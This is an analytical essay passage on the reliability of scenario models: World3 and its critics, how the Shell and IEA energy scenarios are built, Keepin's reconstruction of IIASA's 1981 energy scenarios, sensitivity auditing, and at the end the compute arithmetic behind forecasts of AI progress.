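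A computer can draw a smooth curve from relationships that nobody has measured. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) sums up the economist William Nordhaus's 1973 criticism of World2's method as "measurements without data".

World3 was based on more evidence, but the amount varied widely between parts of the model. The team had figures on steel consumption in many countries to estimate how resource use rises with income, but almost no data on how global pollution affects life expectancy. They tried several curves for the pollution effect, found that the choice didn't change the overall pattern, and kept one in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and pollution at a hundred times that level has a large one. Hayes counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and other fixed values. Only 33 of the equations track stocks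 and flows, which have to add up. The rest can take almost any form, and the team published no statistical analysis of the errors.

Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, report that P. Vermeulen and D. C. de Jongh tested the model's parameters in 1976 and found that changing three of them by 10 per cent each in 1975 was enough to avert the population collapse. In one of the combinations Vermeulen and de Jongh tested, industry needs more capital per unit of output, people consume more of the output, and capital wears out sooner.

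Such small changes can matter so much because growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, new capital and worn-out capital. Suppose that in the invented economy people consume 40 per cent of output, and farms and services take 35 per cent, which leaves a quarter to become new capital. The three changes cut new capital from 7.9 to 6.0 units a year and raise worn-out capital from 5.0 to 5.6, so growth drops from 2.9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. All three changes slow industry, so they also move the model towards the policy that the MIT team recommended.

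### Patterns instead of dates

The book had already answered some of these objections. Meadows and colleagues wrote that they were looking for "behavior modes", meaning whether a quantity grows, levels off, oscillates or collapses. They compared this to throwing a ball. Anyone can predict that it will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go takes precise information about the throw and the wind. They left the vertical scales off their graphs for this reason. They also argued that the feedback loops matter far more than the exact numbers, so better data might change when a collapse happens but not whether it happens. In their reply to Sussex, they accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems".

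This is a good answer to critics who say a date was wrong, but a weak one to Vermeulen and de Jongh, whose small changes altered the pattern as well as the timing. The book also went beyond describing patterns and made conditional forecasts. It called a sudden decline the "most probable result" of present trends, and stated that without major change growth would certainly stop within a century.

Heath and colleagues tested the reply by running World3 a million times with randomly varied inputs. The results varied widely, and in some runs population peaked above ten billion, about three billion more than in the standard run. But most runs had the same shape, and futures without a severe decline were improbable. In two of a sample of 100 runs, population was still rising slowly in 2100, with no sudden fall.

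Both findings can be right, because Vermeulen and de Jongh changed sensitive parameters in combination, while random variation seldom pushes several of them the same way. In *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) say they think the early sensitivity studies led to some incorrect conclusions because those studies assessed the inputs too generally.

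The million runs support the MIT team's claim about patterns, but only within the model. Heath and colleagues had to choose many of the ranges by judgement, and they varied the model's numbers but not its equations. If the equations leave out something important, such as prices that encourage people to replace a scarce metal, every run leaves it out.

### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared the original version of World3 with 30 years of data in 2008 and with 40 years in 2012, and the standard run fitted best both times. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four runs of the 2005 version with data on ten variables, including population, food, pollution and human welfare. The four were the standard run, one with doubled resources, one with very strong technology and one with a stabilised world. The doubled-resources and technology runs fitted best, and the stabilised-world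 run fitted worst.

Nebel and colleagues also used the 2005 version, with eight data series covering up to 50 years. They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the error. The table gives some of their results, where a lower number means a closer fit.

| Error | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight series, weighted | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
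| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The standard run scores only slightly better overall than the doubled-resources run, and the result could easily depend on the weights. The two runs differ mainly in whether resources or pollution end growth, and these sectors have the poorest data. Nobody knows the total stock of resources, so the researchers used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in, and they used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to represent all pollution.

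Recalibration improved the total fit by 18 per cent, but some of the new values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than 110. The share of people in the labour force rises from 0.75 to 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1. The average lifetime of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, but the starting value may have been a mistake, since factories that wore out in two years could hardly have supported a growing economy. An algorithm that adjusts 35 parameters can improve a model's fit to the data without making the model more realistic.

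The main problem is that the runs have mostly matched one another so far, and better data would not have solved it. In the earlier calculation, use of a 250-year supply and use of a 500-year supply both grow by 4 per cent a year, so the records of use are identical for 60 years, until the smaller supply runs out. World3 gives some earlier warning, because extraction gets harder. But in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today*, Herrington similarly explains that the data fit the runs closely "for now" because the runs diverge significantly only after 2020. She still thinks decades of accuracy are a reason to take the model seriously. That accuracy does show that the trends of 1970 continued for a long time. The poor fit of the stabilised world shows less, since that run assumes policies that governments never adopted.

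The years after 2020 are hard to interpret. Nebel and colleagues point to falling human welfare from 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020, the first since 1964, but the covid-19 pandemic is an obvious cause of both, and World3 can't represent short-term events like that. In their recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030, though they warn that the timing is unreliable and that the model is valid only while the curves are rising. If industrial output is still growing strongly in 2035, that will count against the recalibrated run, but it will not refute the book's broader claim that growth must end before 2100.

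## Which models stand behind the Shell and IEA scenarios?

The World3 team based its account of the future on the model's graphs. The oil company Shell began with stories and took more than thirty years to build a lasting model to go with them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments, starts from a large model, and its scenarios differ mainly in the policies they assume. Shell and the IEA both publish global energy scenarios, but their numbers mean different things.

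### How Shell came to use a model

In the 1960s Shell planned with a single forecast. In 1967 its planners expected the world outside the Communist countries to use 485 exajoules of energy in 2000. Actual use was about 325 exajoules, so the forecast was nearly 50 per cent too high. Shell gives these figures in a 2017 guide to its model.

Ted Newland and Pierre Wack began writing scenarios at Shell in the late 1960s to replace forecasts. Wack called modelling "the enemy of thought", while Newland wanted numbers "to show careful thought behind the ideas". Their 1973 scenario "The Rapids", about the conditions for an oil crisis, contained few numbers. The next year the team tried a global model with 3,000 equations. It took 20 hours to run on a mainframe and won little support because people couldn't see how its parts were connected. The scenarios relied mainly on stories through the 1980s,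 and the team was still working out oil demand on paper in 1992.

Shell began building its World Energy Model in 2005 and first used it for scenarios in 2008. The 2017 guide describes the second version. ORTEC, a contractor, has since helped rebuild the model, so some details have probably changed since the guide. According to the guide, Shell once used numbers to reflect its stories and now uses the model to test them.

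### What Shell's stories set and what the model calculates

The model covers 82 countries individually and groups the rest, year by year to 2100. The scenario team sets 75 inputs for each story.

| Part of the model | What the team sets to fit the story | What the model calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Population, income, efficiency of equipment | How much energy each sector of each country needs |
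| Choice | Technology costs, taxes, people's preferences | The share of each fuel |
| Supply | Building speed, access to resources, public acceptance | How much each source can deliver, and where demand goes if one runs short |

Demand follows what Shell calls an energy ladder. Very poor countries use little more energy as their economies start to grow. Demand growth speeds up at an average income of about $4,000 a person and slows again at about $15,000, when households have most of the heating or cooling they want and the economy moves towards services.

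For fuel choices, the model doesn't assume that everyone buys the cheapest option. It uses a logit curve, which turns a difference in cost into market shares. With two ways of heating a home, the share that chooses electricity is

1 / (1 + e^(k × (E − G)))

where E and G are the monthly costs of electricity and gas, and k measures how strongly people react to cost. Suppose that gas costs $100, electricity costs $120 and k is 0.05. About 27 per cent of homes then choose electricity. If the story describes people who dislike gas in their kitchens, the team can add that preference as if it were money. A preference worth $30 brings the effective cost of electricity down to $90, and its share rises to 62 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) A storyline about changing attitudes can therefore reach the model, but somebody has to decide that the attitude is worth $30.

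Prices connect the three parts and help the team notice contradictions. If a story's inputs produce extremely high or low prices, the team asks whether the people in the story would really carry on as described, then revises the inputs and reruns the model. Model results can also change a story's emphasis. While the team was developing the 2013 scenario "Oceans", the model showed strong, long-lasting growth in electricity use, so the writers gave electricity a bigger part in the story.

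The guide warns that a model's structure can determine the story, and that a focus on technology and costs can leave too little room for politics and behaviour, which often matter more. (Critics had raised a similar worry about IIASA's 1981 study of world energy.) To avoid this, Shell sets many inputs outside the model, so that the team can describe energy systems that work differently. The team, rather than the equations, then has to keep the inputs consistent. If a story has compact cities, for example, the team has to remember that these reduce travel, favour public transport and make electric vehicles easier to adopt.

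The guide also says the model can reveal "what you need to believe to see a particular outcome". I think this describes the model better than "testing" does, because a result that follows from 75 chosen inputs can be no sounder than those choices.

### Shell's scenarios on security, AI and 1.5 °C

Shell added AI to its scenarios in 2025. The latest set, *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), has three stories. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first. In "Surge", AI transforms the economy. In "Horizon", the world limits warming to 1.5 °C.

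In Surge, AI both raises and lowers emissions. Data centres use far more electricity, but AI also helps to run power grids and lowers the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air. A boom also lets private companies build carbon capture and storage sooner. The storyline doesn't determine which effect is larger. The modellers have to choose how fast the economy grows and how much cheaper the equipment becomes, and past data offer little guidance on how a transformative technology would affect either.

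Archipelagos and Surge are exploratory scenarios, which means the team doesn't decide outcomes such as warming beforehand. In Archipelagos, warming in 2100 rose from 2.2 °C in the previous version to 2.5 °C after Shell assumed slower economic growth, more concern with security and less support for new low-carbon technologies.

Horizon is a normative scenario, in which Shell fixes the 1.5 °C limit first and then works out how the world could meet it, using assumptions it considers technically possible "but not necessarily plausible". Because the limit is an input, Horizon isn't evidence that the world will stay within it. The 2017 guide describes the model as a simulation that doesn't search for a way to reach a target. If that still holds, modellers presumably adjust building speeds, policies and preferences until emissions are low enough. The most informative part is how far they have to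 change those inputs, and Shell concludes that meeting the limit would be extremely challenging.

### The IEA's model and its policy assumptions

The IEA publishes its main scenarios each autumn in the *World Energy Outlook*. It produces them with the Global Energy and Climate Model, which merges two earlier IEA models. The IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model* describes the model as a large simulation with some optimisation, covering 29 regions and every part of the energy system. It also projects the electricity use of data centres, which is a useful comparison for AI scenarios.

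IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) sets out the rules for the 2026 scenarios. They all start from the same data and use the same paths for population and economic growth, and they differ mainly in what governments do.

- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place by August 2026, and lets temporary ones expire.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategies, and extends temporary policies. It doesn't assume that governments meet broad goals such as those of the Paris Agreement.
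- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario works backwards from a goal, as Shell's Horizon does.

The IEA's main scenarios share one path of economic growth, which makes them easier to compare, because a difference in oil demand can't come from one world being richer than another. Shell's scenarios are harder to compare because the economy grows more slowly in Archipelagos, but this lets Shell describe a world in which governments' distrust of one another makes everyone poorer, an effect the IEA's main scenarios leave out.

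The IEA also assumes that new technologies spread more slowly in Current Policies than in Stated Policies, and generally more slowly than they have in recent years. The gap between the two scenarios therefore combines the effect of the laws with a judgement about how fast people will buy new equipment. Treating the whole gap as the effect of government policy overstates that effect.

The 2026 scenarios also share an event, the war in the Middle East, which has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait usually carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Energy models cannot calculate when a war will stop affecting energy supplies, so the timing belongs in the storyline. The IEA assumes that exports recover as 2027 begins and that ships pass freely by the end of that year. It added a separate "Low Hormuz Case" to examine whether the world could manage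 without the strait.

### The return of Current Policies

The IEA brought back its Current Policies scenario in November 2025, having left it out of its outlooks since 2019. That July, US energy secretary Chris Wright had called the agency's modelling of a peak in fossil fuels "total nonsense" and said the US would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. The US pays 14 per cent of the agency's budget, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025). AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, concluded that the agency had revived the scenario under pressure from Washington.

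The IEA gave other reasons. It told The Irish Times that the outlook had become more uncertain and that its member governments wanted several scenarios. Fatih Birol, who runs the agency, said that governments' policies now "diverge substantially", as New Energy World (2025) reported. These reasons don't rule out pressure, and the timing makes it hard to believe that pressure played no part. A model can calculate a scenario once somebody has defined it, but choosing which scenarios to publish is political as well as technical.

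Mark Mills, who heads the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US think tank, welcomed the change. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, Mills (2026) argues that the earlier scenarios depended on aspirations and promises, and that Current Policies is a more realistic baseline. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) says the scenario assumes that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have announced. Governments do break promises, but Current Policies also makes a strong assumption, despite its name, because it would be strange if no government passed another energy law for 25 years.

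### Oil demand in 2035

The world used about 100 million barrels of oil a day in 2024. The table shows 2035 oil use under each scenario.

| Outlook | Scenario or case | What governments do | Oil in 2035 (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Current Policies | Keep only the policies already in force | 105 |
| 2025 | Stated Policies | Also carry out firm plans | About 100 |
| 2026 | Stated Policies | Also carry out firm plans, including responses to the war | Just over 101 |
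| 2026 | Additional Response Case | Turn early signals about energy security into policy | 97 |

The 2025 figures come from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) and Fortune (2025). The 2026 figures come from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

Cars account for much of the gap of 5 million barrels a day between the two 2025 scenarios. In Stated Policies, electric cars spread quickly enough for oil demand to peak at around 102 million barrels a day by 2030. In Current Policies, according to IEA's *Expanding the world we know*, sales of electric vehicles stall in regions without strong policy support, with China and Europe as the main exceptions. A car that travels 12,000 kilometres a year on 7 litres per 100 kilometres burns a little over five barrels a year, so 5 million barrels a day would fuel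 about 350 million such cars. Part of the gap comes from aircraft and the chemical industry, which also use more oil in Current Policies.

In the IEA's 2025 Current Policies scenario, oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050, and S&P Global (2025) reports that the price passes $100 a barrel. Shell's modellers would take such a high price as a reason to go back to the story and ask whether drivers in oil-importing countries would keep buying petrol cars, and whether their governments would leave every policy unchanged. Shell reports that oil demand is falling after 2040 in its scenarios, including Archipelagos, where support for low-carbon technology is weak. The IEA's scenario therefore has higher long-run oil demand than Shell's scenarios do. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, expects still more, at 123 million barrels a day in 2050.

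The Hormuz crisis partly tested how governments and buyers respond. The 2026 version of Current Policies already includes some changes in behaviour, such as people buying more electric cars and rooftop solar panels. The Additional Response Case goes further, and oil demand falls to 85 million barrels a day by 2050. Reuters reports that electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels a day in this case. That figure is presumably relative to a world without electric vehicles, because Stated Policies already contains many of them and total demand in the two scenarios differs by only 4.4 million barrels a day in 2035.

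Evans found that the main scenarios changed little between the two outlooks, despite what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. In the 2025 outlook, the Current Policies and Stated Policies projections for oil in 2035 differ by about 5 million barrels a day. The Stated Policies projection changed by about 1 million barrels a day between the two outlooks, a period that included the war. Most governments had not yet turned their reactions into plans firm enough to be included in the scenario.

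### Solar power and the defence that scenarios aren't forecasts

The best-known complaint about the IEA's record concerns solar power. Through the 2010s, successive outlooks projected roughly constant annual additions of solar capacity in the agency's central scenario, the forerunner of Stated Policies. Actual additions kept growing, so each new outlook started from a higher level, then again projected little further growth in annual additions.

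Small differences in such an assumption grow quickly. If the world adds 50 gigawatts of solar power every year for ten years, the total added is 500 gigawatts. If the additions start at 50 gigawatts and grow by 25 per cent a year, the total is about 1,660.

The IEA replies that none of its scenarios is a forecast. Each one works out the consequences of certain policies, and governments later adopted new policies that sped up solar power. This is a fair reply to anyone who only compares an old projection with what happened, but it can't explain all of the error. The scenarios also include estimates of how fast factories expand, how quickly costs fall and how many panels people buy under a given policy, and these can be wrong even if the policies stay as assumed. Years of misses in the same direction are also hard to attribute to bad luck. The British consortium's limit on solar panels was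 also too low, although its researchers raised it once they saw the boom.

To find out how much of an old outlook's error came from its policy assumptions, an agency could rerun it with the policies that governments actually adopted. The remaining error would come from the model and its other inputs. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA describes the Current Policies scenario as cautious about new technology, which warns readers that real growth may be faster. The IEA gives no such warning for Stated Policies, so that scenario's solar figures are fairer to check against later results.

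Shell's approach has the same problem. Its model limits how fast new technologies can grow, based on the experience of leading countries, and that limit will be too low if a later country builds faster than any before it.

### Twelve British exercises in hindsight

A fairer test of a set of scenarios is whether it covered what happened and varied the things that turned out to matter. Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues applied this test in *Energy scenario choices* to twelve influential studies of UK energy from 1978 to 2002. The first, a government paper, contained a single forecast, though its writers described it as covering "a wide range of possible futures".

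Seven of the studies gave full figures for the country's energy demand. Their combined ranges included the path demand actually took, but some of the studies did badly individually. The government's 1995 and 2000 projections varied only economic growth and fuel prices, and actual demand moved outside their range. The scenarios from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, which looked extreme at the time, came closer to the actual path than the government's 1979 forecast did.

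The studies were worse at anticipating causes. None of those written in the 1980s and 1990s considered the privatisation of gas and electricity, which changed who built power stations and why. They barely mentioned the decline of heavy industry. All the studies assumed steady economic growth, so none allowed for a recession like the one after 2008. Nearly all the factors they varied were numbers that a model could take as inputs, such as growth rates and fuel prices. Only the last study, from 2002, varied how the country was governed.

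This seems to support starting with stories, as Shell does, because a writer can easily include a change such as the privatisation of an industry. The support is indirect, since the study didn't examine Shell's scenarios, and writers can miss things too. Most studies in the 1970s and 1980s missed the coming "dash for gas", when power companies turned from coal to gas. The technology was well known, but experts agreed that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known".

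One model did show a large role for gas, in a 1982 run by researchers at the University of Birmingham that simulated the whole energy system without nuclear power. Britain never gave up nuclear power, and it later switched to gas mainly because of air pollution from coal. But the unlikely assumption still led to an outcome that the experts had ruled out, which is a good argument for running a few scenarios that nobody expects.

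The study also found that scenarios reflect the worries of their day. Oil prices dominated after the crises of the 1970s, and scenarios without nuclear power appeared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the US. Shell's AI story of 2025 and the IEA's Hormuz cases of 2026 fit the pattern. Both subjects are sensible, but a reader planning for 2050 might look first at what a set of scenarios holds constant. The IEA's main scenarios all assume the same economic growth, so comparing them can't show how a long recession would affect oil demand.

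## How can one tell whether a model or its authors produced a result?

Readers of a Shell or IEA scenario can look up many of the modellers' assumptions, but they can't as easily tell how much the model added to them. In the early 1980s the mathematician Bill Keepin analysed one of the largest energy studies of the time and concluded that its models had added very little to the assumptions.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together researchers from East and West. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part in its energy programme, which began in 1973 under Wolf Häfele. In 1981 the team published *Energy in a Finite World*, which described how the world could supply itself with energy up to 2030.

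The study had two main scenarios, "High" and "Low", which differed mostly in economic growth. *Global and long-range picture of energy developments* reports that world energy use rises from 8.2 terawatts, averaged over the year, to 22 in Low and 35 in High by 2030. McDonald (1981) wrote in the study's executive summary, *Energy in a Finite World*, that the scenarios were "in no sense" attempts at prediction.

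### Three models in a loop

The team divided the world into seven regions and used three models for each.

- MEDEE-2 calculated how much energy people would need, from assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles.
- MESSAGE found the cheapest way to supply that energy, within limits on mining, imports and the speed of building power stations.
- IMPACT calculated the investment, land, water and labour that this supply would take.

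IIASA's published diagram had an arrow from IMPACT back to the economic assumptions, so that the team could repeat the loop until everything agreed. Häfele called this a "highly iterative model set" in *Need for Nuclear Power Worldwide*.

### Rebuilding the scenarios by hand

Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. Michael Thompson, an anthropologist at the institute, describes the work in *Among the Energy Tribes* (1984). Keepin tested how much of the modelling he could remove and found that he could remove all of it without changing the scenarios.

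In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) treated the three models as a black box, comparing their inputs with their outputs and ignoring the equations in between. He took the models' figures for electricity and liquid fuel demand as given, worked out the supply with a hand calculator, and called the results "scenariettes".

Keepin's oil calculation for the region that includes Western Europe and Japan shows his method. The inputs gave the region 17.48 terawatt-years of cheap oil and a limit on how much it could pump each year. He assumed that it always pumped the maximum. By 2015 it had used 16.88 terawatt-years, and by 2020 it would have used 18.18, so the cheap oil ran out between those dates and he switched to the next cheapest kind. For imports he copied the import limit. His results were almost identical to the published scenario. Coal was simpler still,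 because the model's output matched the limit on mining throughout the fifty years.

For electricity he used the cheapest source up to its limit, then the next cheapest, until he had met demand. The limits on most technologies came from one formula:

y(t) = γ × y(t−1) + g

Here y(t) is the capacity a region can add each year in period t, g is the amount it can add at the start, and γ is a growth factor. The published High scenario for the same region matched his version until 2010, then diverged slightly because MESSAGE included a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

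The scenarios relied heavily on the fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. According to Keepin, the reactor's growth followed directly from γ, g and a start date, all of which the team chose. A reader of the graph could easily have mistaken this growth for a finding of the model.

Keepin didn't rebuild the demand figures, so the test shows nothing about how much MEDEE-2 added. He also stressed that he was criticising only the scenarios, and that many of the 140 scientists had little to do with them.

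Schrattenholzer, a member of the team, explains in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984) why the match was so close. In the late 1970s many people doubted that the world could meet its energy demand. The team therefore raised the limits on supply and lowered demand until the two just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization". As a result, MESSAGE could produce almost no other mix.

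### Small changes in cost

Where MESSAGE had more than one option, tiny differences in cost determined which one it selected. The study assumed these costs for electricity, in 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year (8,760 kilowatt-hours). The last column shows Keepin's test, which raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 per cent.

| Source | Cost in the study | Cost if nuclear is 16% dearer |
|---|---|---|
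| Hydroelectric | 85 | 85 |
| Ordinary (light-water) reactor, cheap uranium | 136 | 158 |
| Ordinary reactor, after cheap uranium runs out | 146 | 169 |
| Fast breeder | 143 | 166 |
| Coal | 152–154 | 152–154 |

In the region that includes Western Europe and Japan, cheap uranium runs out in 2005. The cost of ordinary reactors then jumps by $10, which leaves breeders $3, or 2 per cent, cheaper, and MESSAGE builds them as fast as the limits allow. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the team had counted only 1.6 per cent of the uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that raising this to 8.7 per cent would postpone the jump beyond 2030, so the region would never build a breeder.

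Keepin then raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 per cent and the limit on coal mining by 7 per cent in the Low scenario for the US and Canada. These changes increased coal's share of electricity in 2030 from 8 to 85 per cent and reduced nuclear power's share from 77 per cent to zero.

In a reply published by IIASA, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), Häfele and Rogner put Keepin's changes into MESSAGE and found that nuclear power remained in the results, with an average output of 160 gigawatts in 2030. They also found that his 7 per cent figure referred to all the coal mined over fifty years. In 2030 alone, his version needed almost 40 per cent more coal than the annual limit allowed.

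That correction is fair, because 40 per cent is not a minor change. But their own rerun supports Keepin's main point. With the coal limit only 7 per cent higher, nuclear output in 2030 fell from 491 gigawatts to 160, and coal output rose from 52 to 382. When they allowed the extra 40 per cent of coal, nuclear output fell to 17 gigawatts.

Costs were also very uncertain. According to Keepin, the real costs of coal and nuclear electricity had both more than doubled from the study's figures by 1982. A 1975 IIASA report on an earlier version of the model had found that one technology's share of supply could range from nothing to over 70 per cent as costs varied. Keepin found no mention of that result in the later documentation, and Häfele's team called several of its own conclusions "robust".

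### Judgement presented as calculation

Brian Wynne, who studied how governments use science, distinguishes iteration from re-running in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983). In iteration, a model corrects its own results by a fixed rule that anyone can repeat, whereas re-running means that people look at the output, change the inputs and try again until they are satisfied. IIASA's documents described iteration, but the scenarios came mostly from re-running. The feedback from IMPACT existed only "in theory", according to the study's own technical volume, and in 1983 the energy group published a new diagram that showed most of the adjusting happening outside the models.

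Wynne objected that IIASA's judgements passed through the models uncorrected and came out looking like objective results. He did not object to judgement itself, which scenario panels in story-and-simulation also use and acknowledge in their reports. He thought scientists can earn trust either by letting outsiders check every step or by building a record of good judgement, and that IIASA wanted the benefits of both approaches without accepting their obligations. Wynne (1984), in *The institutional context of science, models, and policy*, described models as "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority".

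Some colleagues told Keepin that he had only found out what every modeller already knew. Wynne found that the study's documents and other experts' opinions contradicted this claim. Thompson, who compared such modelling to a long circular walk from A back to A, objected that if everybody knew, the sponsors had knowingly spent millions to get back what the team put in.

Häfele and Rogner replied that the numbers were only one part of the study. The team had first examined energy resources, then constraints such as time, land and climate, and only then used models. The models kept thousands of figures consistent and were never meant to forecast. Häfele and Rogner considered the informal judgement between model runs a virtue. They also thought rebuilding a scenario was easy once other people had worked out the inputs. To set the coal limits, for example, the team had to consult mining experts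 and estimate how much coal exporters would sell and harbours could handle.

This last point is good, and a summary of expert opinion on coal would have been useful in itself. But the technical volume called some of its other inputs "guesstimates" and gave little evidence for them. It also devoted about 300 of its 850 pages to the scenarios, which is a lot for a minor part. The reply accepts that people, not the models, settled the most important numbers. Readers needed to know that so they could ask who the experts were and who disagreed with them.

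Schrattenholzer (1993), in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, found that total energy use in the Low scenario stayed close to actual use up to 1990. For 2020, it was near the middle of the projections other analysts were making in 1992. Nuclear power was furthest off, at three or more times the middle projection for 2020. So the IIASA study did well on total demand, which Keepin had not tested, and badly on the number he had found most fragile. One case can't show that fragile results usually turn out wrong, and good judgement can produce an accurate total with or without a model.

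### Four checks

The dispute suggests four checks that readers can apply to any scenario with numbers.

Readers can test this by combining the few inputs that seem most important with simple arithmetic, without the model. If the answer comes out almost the same, whoever chose the inputs produced the result. This isn't a fault in itself, since a simple calculation is easier to check than a complicated one. It becomes a fault when the authors cite the model as independent support for their assumptions.

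**Does the result survive plausible changes of input?** The changes have to be as large as the real uncertainty and of the right kind. IIASA tested a doubling of all electricity costs, and demand fell by only 8 per cent. But doubling every cost leaves the cheapest source cheapest, so the test could not reveal the switch from nuclear power to coal. Energy modellers now call such switching "penny-switching". *Global sensitivity analysis to enhance the transparency and rigour* explains the term and recommends varying many uncertain inputs together. A logit curve like the one in Shell's model also softens the switch. With k at 0.05 again, a $3 advantage would give breeders about 54 per cent of a market they shared with ordinary reactors, whereas MESSAGE would give them all the new construction.

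One test is whether the result responds to inputs that ought to matter. A result can stay the same because the modellers' constraints prevent it from changing. Häfele and Rogner pointed out that in the region with Western Europe and Japan, more expensive nuclear power could not bring in more coal, because coal was already at its limit. The energy mix there looks stable only because of that limit. Keepin called this "pseudo-robustness". MESSAGE could also limit pollution, but the team didn't use that option, so the amount of coal in the scenarios could not respond to the damage it would cause. Critics later found a similar insensitivity in the timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025.

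One way to tell is to check whether the modelers required the result in advance. IIASA concluded that the world had the resources to meet its energy needs in 2030. But the team had adjusted supply and demand until they matched, so the models could hardly have produced any other result. The useful finding, as with Shell's Horizon, is how far the team had to stretch its assumptions.

The table applies the checks to three results. A "no" in the second row is a warning, and a "yes" in the last row means the result can't count as a finding.

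| Check | IIASA's energy supply | The invented town's limit of 1,530 hectares | World3's growth and collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt without the model? | Yes, almost exactly | Yes, in one line | Only roughly, since the overshoot depends on many linked delays |
| Survives plausible changes? | No, for electricity | Partly, since a lower river limit gives 1,430 | In most random runs, but not when three sensitive inputs change together |
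| Responds to what matters? | Not to pollution | Not to wells | Not to prices that make people replace scarce metals |
| Answer a condition of the run? | Yes, that supply meets demand | No, though the river limit is an input | No, but the stable runs were |

### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues later turned similar concerns into a formal procedure called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the inputs change. Sensitivity auditing also examines how people chose the inputs and the question, and what they use the answer for. A teaching guide, *Sensitivity Analysis*, lists its seven rules. Put simply, they tell the auditor to:

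1. check whether somebody is using the model mainly to persuade;
2. hunt for hidden assumptions;
3. look for "garbage in, garbage out", including cases where a definite answer is possible only because the modellers played down the uncertainty of the inputs;
4. find the sensitive assumptions before critics do;
5. be transparent;
6. do the right sums;
7. concentrate on the main question, and explore all the assumptions together.

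The sixth rule goes furthest beyond the four checks, because a model can pass all four and still be applied to the wrong question. Critics of IIASA's study complained that it neglected small, local energy sources and ways of reducing demand. Rerunning MESSAGE with different costs would not have addressed that complaint.

A related method, NUSAP, records where each number came from. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority). For IIASA's ordinary reactor, the numeral is 136 and the unit is dollars per kilowatt-year. The study gave no spread because it used a single estimate of each technology's cost for all fifty years. Assessment and pedigree cover how good the information is and how people produced it. Here the team had averaged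 many sources and called the result "highly judgmental". A reader who saw that entry beside the $3 advantage of breeders would have had reason to doubt the advantage without running the model.

In *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making*, Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues (2023) revisited the IIASA case and recommended both methods. They argue that energy models can create too much certainty about some policies and so rule out others too early. They also applied the methods to a model used for British energy policy and to the ecological footprint, an indicator of human demands on nature.

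All of these checks require access to the inputs. Keepin had a 570-page volume on the models and the team's computer printouts, and Häfele and Rogner could reasonably say that the documentation had been good enough for him to do his work. But it was incomplete. In the Low scenario for the region covering South and Southeast Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, cheap uranium lasts beyond 2030, so breeder reactors should never become the cheaper option, yet the region builds them at the maximum rate. Keepin found the likely reason in the input files, which set the cost of coal power below the published figure for the first 25 years without any mention in the documentation.

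## How does counting orders of magnitude support stories of AI progress?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for rapid AI progress in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, counts powers of ten to argue that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Readers can reproduce the calculation in a few lines because he published it, whereas Keepin needed IIASA's documentation and printouts to rebuild its energy scenarios by hand.

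### The units

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of top speed achieved

*my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is an example of how outsiders use this formula. It starts from 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Running for three months at 40 per cent of top speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would make 10^27 a reasonable guess for Claude Mythos, a large model from the AI company Anthropic. The same work would take 300,000 of Amazon's slower Trainium 2 chips, so analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e).

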